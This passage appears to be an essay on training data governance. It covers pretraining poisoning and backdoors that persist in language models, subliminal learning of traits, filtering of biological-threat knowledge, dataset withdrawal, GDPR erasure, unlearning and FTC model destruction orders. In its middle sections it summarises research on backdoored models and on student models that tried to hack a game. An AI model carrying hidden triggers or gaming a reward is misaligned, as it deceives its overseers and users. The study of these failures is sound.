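Judging a dataset by its averages can therefore miss documents that affect a model. A summary that lists only the most-scraped web domains, as the EU now requires, could omit the source of the planted documents. But somebody designed those documents to have an effect. Even then 100 of them were too few, so most stray documents presumably have much less effect.

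Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. More worryingly, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors lasted through later training and grew stronger with model size, while the poisoned models performed normally on ordinary tests. That study tested persistence by poisoning a fixed 0.1% of the data, so it does not show that 250 documents would be enough to create a lasting backdoor.

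*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Neither a human reader nor a keyword filter would detect this preference in the data.

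It is still unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two small open-weight models. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest at particular add-on sizes and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13% without them.

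By contrast, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that both preferences and abilities transferred from teacher to student. Training on unrelated data raised one student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. None of the students matched its teacher. Subliminal learning seems real but unreliable, and it is too early to assume that it is common in commercial models.

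Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can also occur between different models when the training questions are broad. The same list of numbers may therefore be harmless to one model and pass a preference to another, so nobody can fully judge whether such a dataset is clean without knowing which model will learn from it. This is close to Thylstrup and colleagues' claim that data and models shape one another.

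The trace may still be detectable. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that located much of the effect in a few "divergence tokens", where teacher models with different traits would have produced different numbers. Masking those tokens mostly removed the transfer. Finding them requires comparing teachers, which someone who has only downloaded the dataset may be unable to do.

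### Filtering out a defined hazard

Filtering works well for some kinds of knowledge, even if small traces can have large effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a language model with little knowledge of biological threats. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training.

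The filtered models scored near chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge and showed no observed loss of ability elsewhere. They also resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Those safeguards failed even when the researchers retrained the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles. That failure supports the 2022 article's point about residue, since the knowledge had evidently stayed in the models. The results also suggest keeping the material out from the start, a remedy not discussed in the article.

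In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual medical words and phrases slowed the largest model's learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with about a 30-fold cut for removing whole documents. Models evidently learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an earlier model, had picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

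Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and neither tested the ability to carry out an attack. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that some texts build an ability without containing the knowledge that a classifier looks for.

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. They suspect that facts about pathogens come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits well with Thylstrup's examples, because "toxic" speech is the category whose meaning varies most between communities, and filters may also control it least.

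The dataset critics would ask who defines the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not confront this problem, and they take an existing set of exam questions as their target. They cite the survey by Paullada and colleagues on how hard it is to curate web-scale data, and they list cultural bias among the known faults of content moderation. For pathogens, a target set by specialists seems defensible, even if its boundaries are disputed. Rathi and Radford had to separate medicine from ordinary biology, and their filter also made the models slightly worse at biology.

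Commercial filters cover much looser categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with personal data that the developers considered unnecessary for training or "undesirable on integrity grounds". People outside a company have good reason to want a say in what those phrases cover.

It is harder to give people a say in how their writing is judged when the material is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. A full public record of what a biological-threat filter removed would let critics check its boundaries, but it would also show would-be attackers what to read. Giving independent reviewers confidential access might work as a compromise, though the people whose writing was removed would still have to trust the reviewers.

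## Deleting data and what remains of it

In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people. Microsoft researchers had gathered the pictures from the web to train face recognition systems. Despite its name, the dataset included journalists and activists as well as film stars. Critics had published two reports on it, the second days before Microsoft took it down. In June Microsoft told the press that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over".

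Thylstrup uses the terms "remains" and "response-ability" for what people have to keep returning to after the data is gone and its makers have answered for it once. She doesn't reject deletion or accountability, but a linear view of them would treat the matter as finished at that point.

The remains of MS-Celeb-1M include copies on other people's computers, altered versions of the dataset and models trained on the faces. The feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Karen Barad write "response-ability" with a hyphen, which stresses the ability to respond. For Microsoft, a continuing duty to respond might have meant giving the real reason for the withdrawal, trying to reach people who held copies, and giving the people in the pictures a place to complain years later.

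In 2024 Thylstrup returned to the first idea in *Vexed Intimacies*, written with Daniela Agostinho, who studies colonial archives and the care and display of contested histories. Its subtitle, *Attuning to Remains in Encounters with Datasets*, emphasizes how people approach a dataset that already exists. Curators of colonial photographs face the same problem, since they cannot undo the taking of a picture, and destroying the print may destroy the only trace of the person in it. Keeping the print can also do harm. Tonia Sutherland, who wrote about digital remains for *Uncertain Archives*, argues that images of Black people circulate online in ways that repeat death and trauma.

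### Where the withdrawn faces went

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced what happened to MS-Celeb-1M and two other datasets. One was DukeMTMC, a set of campus surveillance videos that its makers withdrew in the same month as MS-Celeb-1M. The other was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face recognition benchmark that stayed in use. They collected papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, and one researcher recorded which version each paper in a sample of 946 had used.

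| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Code repositories offering trained models | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | not withdrawn |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on each withdrawn dataset, so the full number of uses in 2020 was probably several times higher. Some of those researchers may have started work before April 2019, and nobody knows how many more would have used the data if it had stayed up. But MS-Celeb-1M was still available. Peng and his co-authors found the original on two file-sharing sites, five derived datasets that contained its images, and 20 repositories that still offered models trained on it.

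Some derivatives also raised problems that the originals did not. Across the three datasets, four derivatives added labels for gender, three for race or ethnicity, and two for other attributes such as attractiveness. Another derivative pasted masks onto the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, to help systems recognise people who cover their faces. Such changes can take very little work. A program could crop the Duke videos into a new dataset for matching a person across cameras, and researchers used that version far more than the original.

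The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. Yet 18 of the 21 repositories released their models under licences that permit commercial use. On a discussion site, one programmer wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to trained models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use anecdotal and take no position on whether that use was legal.

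Neither withdrawal came with a clear instruction to stop using the data. Microsoft left filler text on its dataset's website and removed the licence along with everything else. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. A researcher who found a copy in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

Academic journals have a similar problem with retracted papers, which researchers continue to cite. Journals put watermarks and notices on these papers, and a professional body, the Committee on Publication Ethics, gives guidance. A proposed framework for deprecating datasets would adapt these methods. A dataset's makers would publish their reasons for deprecating it, a timetable, a way to appeal and rules on who may still have access. Conferences would check whether authors had used a deprecated dataset. These measures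 would not recall existing copies, but researchers could no longer say they didn't know a dataset had been deprecated.

It also helps with a practical weakness of response-ability: a continuing duty needs somebody to carry it out. Dataset makers change jobs, and university projects run out of money. Peng and his co-authors want to spread the work among makers, users, conference committees and the wider research community. That seems more realistic than expecting a former doctoral student to supervise a dataset indefinitely, though shared duties are also easy to neglect.

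### Four kinds of deletion

People use "deletion" for several acts that leave different things behind:

- **Withdrawing a dataset.** The makers stop distributing it. Existing copies and models stay where they are.
- **Erasing a person's record.** An organisation removes one individual's data from its own systems. A model that has already learned from the record does not change.
- **Removing data's influence from a model.** Engineers alter or rebuild the model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. The files themselves may survive.
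- **Destroying the model.** A developer deletes the weights. The training data may survive, and so may any copies of the model that others have downloaded.

### Erasing a person's record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent or when the organisation no longer needs the data. An organisation that has passed the data on must tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it, given the available technology and the cost. Lawmakers therefore anticipated copies, but such steps would achieve little once a dataset is on a file-sharing site.

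National regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them, published the results in February 2026. EDPB (2026) lists seven recurring issues, including poor internal procedures and too little information for people making requests. Organisations also struggled to set retention periods and to delete data from back-ups. Some used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. According to TechGDPR (2026), a consultancy's summary of the findings, this sometimes meant only masking part of a record or replacing a name with a code.

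The regulators' survey covered 764 organisations, and most of them had received no erasure requests in two years. Regulators had often picked organisations that held a lot of data or sensitive data, so there was probably something to erase. People can't ask for erasure if they don't know who has their data.

It can be hard to find where even an ordinary deletion takes place. A researcher who wanted to see how Danish municipalities delete citizens' data began in a municipal archive, since archivists have always decided what to discard. The archivists said that deletion under the GDPR was the administration's job. Administrative staff worked out what the law required them to delete but left the deleting to the private company that supplied their software. At the company, an external consultant ran the mass deletions. After he gave the command, the data stayed in the file system until the database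 ran its own clean-up, and he had to trust that this would happen.

Staff put off deleting data because they worried that they might need a case again, or that a misfiled document would lead them to delete something the law required them to keep. An IT consultant at one large municipality said that it had only recently started deleting data and that few others dared to start. The interviews covered a small number of people, but a regulator has found similar failures. GRC Report's *Danish Regulator Orders Aalborg Municipality to Address Data Deletion Failures* says that Aalborg kept personal data too long even after internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The regulator gave the municipality until 2 October 2026 to map its systems, delete what was overdue and agree a plan with its suppliers for the rest.

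### Does the right to erasure reach a model?

The GDPR does not mention trained models. Some legal scholars see its technology-neutral wording as a strength, while others think an idea of "forgetting" taken from human memory makes little sense for machine learning.

Whether people can have their data erased from a model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores none, because training breaks text into fragments and turns it into numerical relationships. On that view, a person can object to what a chatbot outputs but cannot demand erasure from the model itself. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December. It said regulators must judge each case individually, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. It also said they may in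 some cases order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

The Board's approach seems better supported, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages of their training text, including contact details. Under that approach, however, a person may need to extract her data from a model to show that the model holds it, and failing to extract it does not show that it is absent.

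### Retraining and unlearning

The most reliable way to remove a record's influence is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model this can cost millions of dollars, so nobody will do it for each request. Engineers can cut the cost by planning ahead, for example by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each, and combining their answers. When someone asks for deletion, the engineers retrain only the model that used that person's record. The combined answers are usually less accurate than those of one model trained on everything.

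In approximate unlearning, engineers train the finished model further so that it gives worse answers about the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. They then compare it with what they would expect from a model retrained without that material. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge may remain in the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods by training "unlearned" models on some of the deleted facts and then asking about others. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy, which they probably could not have done if the other facts had been removed.

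People who ask for unlearning may want their data out of a model, or they may want the model to stop producing certain outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, points out that achieving one does not guarantee the other, a problem that better algorithms would not solve. If a developer retrains a model without any page that names a particular patient, the model might still guess her diagnosis from general patterns when a user describes her symptoms. A filter that blocks her name from every answer leaves whatever the model learned about her in place. Cooper and colleagues also note that unlearning cannot control what users later do with an innocuous output.

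This limits what anyone can reasonably promise. A developer can promise to exclude a document from the next training run and show records that it did, but promising that the model will never again output anything like the document requires continuing checks on its outputs.

### FlexOlmo and the entanglement thesis

FlexOlmo, a language model design that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, builds removal into the architecture. All data owners start from the same model, trained on public data. Each owner, such as a news publisher, copies part of the model and trains the copy on its own texts while the shared model stays frozen. The publisher then hands over the trained copy, known as an expert, and keeps the texts. A component called a router selects which experts to use for each piece of text. If the publisher later withdraws, the operator can remove its expert without retraining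 the rest.

In 2022 Thylstrup and colleagues claimed that reuse makes it impossible to isolate data. FlexOlmo shows that this is not always true. The publisher's texts changed only the publisher's expert, so engineers know exactly which weights to remove. They know this because they kept the parts of the model separate from the start, whereas an ordinary model mixes the influence of all its training data in the same weights.

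Much of the entanglement remains, though. An operator can drop a publisher's entire expert, but removing one reporter's articles from it requires the publisher to retrain it. The operator also cannot remove a document from the shared public model, on which every expert depends. If copies of the publisher's articles were already on the public web, the shared model may have learned from them. And if an operator has trained another model on the full model's answers, that other model keeps some of the expert's influence even after the expert is withdrawn.

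The design narrows the thesis, because whether data and models are separable depends on choices that engineers make before training and on what other people do with the model afterwards. This narrower thesis is more useful to a regulator, who can ask developers to keep sensitive sources separate, but it offers little to people whose data is already in the shared part.

### Ordering a company to destroy its models

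The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a blunter approach. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It also kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

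The FTC reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Because the company must delete the whole model, the FTC avoids the technical argument about how much of a person's data remains in it. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to tell third parties to delete images and the products they had developed from them, which begins to deal with copies held by others.

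These companies all settled, and none was giving up a general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people use. A regulator would find it far harder to order such a model destroyed over a small part of its training data. The remedy also depends on one company controlling the models. If MS-Celeb-1M's makers had faced such an order, they could have destroyed their own models, but not those in 20 repositories belonging to other people.

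### When deletion does the damage

Thylstrup's recent work is often about data that should have survived. According to the University of Copenhagen, her Data Loss project treats loss as an integral part of digitization and studies how people who work with data deal with competing legal duties to preserve and erase it. Frederik Schade, a researcher on the project, starts from a similar idea in *State digitalization and the changing praxis of data destruction in public bureaucracies*, that destroying knowledge is as characteristic of institutions as producing it.

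In April 2025 Thylstrup and Richard Ovenden wrote a *New York Times* essay about the US government's removal of its own data. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary, *New essay in NYT on the systematic deletion of government data* (2025), they argued that erasing scientific data, health guidelines and historical information threatens public wellbeing and democratic accountability, and called for stronger laws to protect public knowledge.

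A more theoretical version followed in May 2026 in *Governing by dismantling* (Ravn, N'Diaye and colleagues, 2026), which Thylstrup co-wrote. The article introduces the term "data stifling" for deliberate interventions in public data systems that degrade knowledge, memory and people's lives. Its case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the advisory body associated with Elon Musk, which it describes as gaining access to sensitive databases, merging databases that agencies had kept apart, and dismantling others. DOGE obtained permission to read, copy and alter data at the National Labor Relations Board, for example, and combined social security, tax and homeland security records to help track immigrants. It also gutted 18F, a digital services agency, and ended the production of some datasets.

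The term covers too much, since merging tax and immigration records makes the people in them easier to find but does not make data disappear. Ravn and colleagues reply that merging stifles privacy and the protection that came from keeping the records apart. That is a fair complaint, but it is different from losing a census series. Their example of 14,000 magnetic tapes is also weak. DOGE claimed to have moved the records to newer storage, and the article gives reasons to worry about that storage but no evidence that anything was lost. The case about discontinued datasets is much stronger, because nobody can go back and take last year's measurements, so a gap in a series is often permanent.

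The article also covers the history behind these events. The US National Archives captured 75 million government web pages in 2004, but stopped this systematic work in 2008, citing its resources and a strict reading of records law. Universities, libraries and the Internet Archive have since done it voluntarily at the end of each presidential term. Volunteers began rescuing data again in 2025, but Ravn and colleagues argue that a country should not have to depend mainly on them.

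### Erasure and preservation together

Response-ability offers a way to reconcile the worry that face datasets survive deletion with the worry that government datasets do not, because it directs attention to the people affected rather than to the files. Strangers used the faces of people in MS-Celeb-1M without asking them. When an official removes health guidelines, the people who rely on them lose something and also have no say. In both cases, somebody with control over data acts without answering to those who bear the consequences. Thylstrup has not stated this as a single rule in the work described here, but it fits both halves of her argument.

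A duty to answer to everyone affected settles the easy cases, but it doesn't determine whose wish should prevail when the same record matters to different people in opposite ways. A family may want a municipality to erase an old child protection file, while the child, now an adult, may need it to prove that the municipality ignored a warning. The Danish archive of referrals that Ratner and Thylstrup studied existed partly to expose such failures.

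Withdrawn training datasets pose the same problem. Crawford and Paglen worried about datasets that disappear while systems trained on them remain in use, because researchers then cannot study what those systems learned. If every copy of MS-Celeb-1M vanished, the people in it would also lose their best way to prove they had been included.

Existing law suggests a partial answer. The GDPR limits the right to erasure where erasing data would seriously impair archiving in the public interest or scientific research. In Denmark, municipalities give the archive a copy of any records it has chosen to preserve before deleting them from caseworkers' systems. Archivists do not need to keep everything. When records were on paper, they sometimes kept only the cases of citizens born on the first of the month, which was enough for historians to study the population.

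Microsoft could have done something similar in 2019 by stopping distribution, publishing its reasons and the licence, and leaving one copy with an independent archive. The archive would have let people check whether their faces were in the dataset and given researchers supervised access. This would not have changed the models in circulation, and a person who wanted every copy of her photograph destroyed would still have had to accept that one remained.
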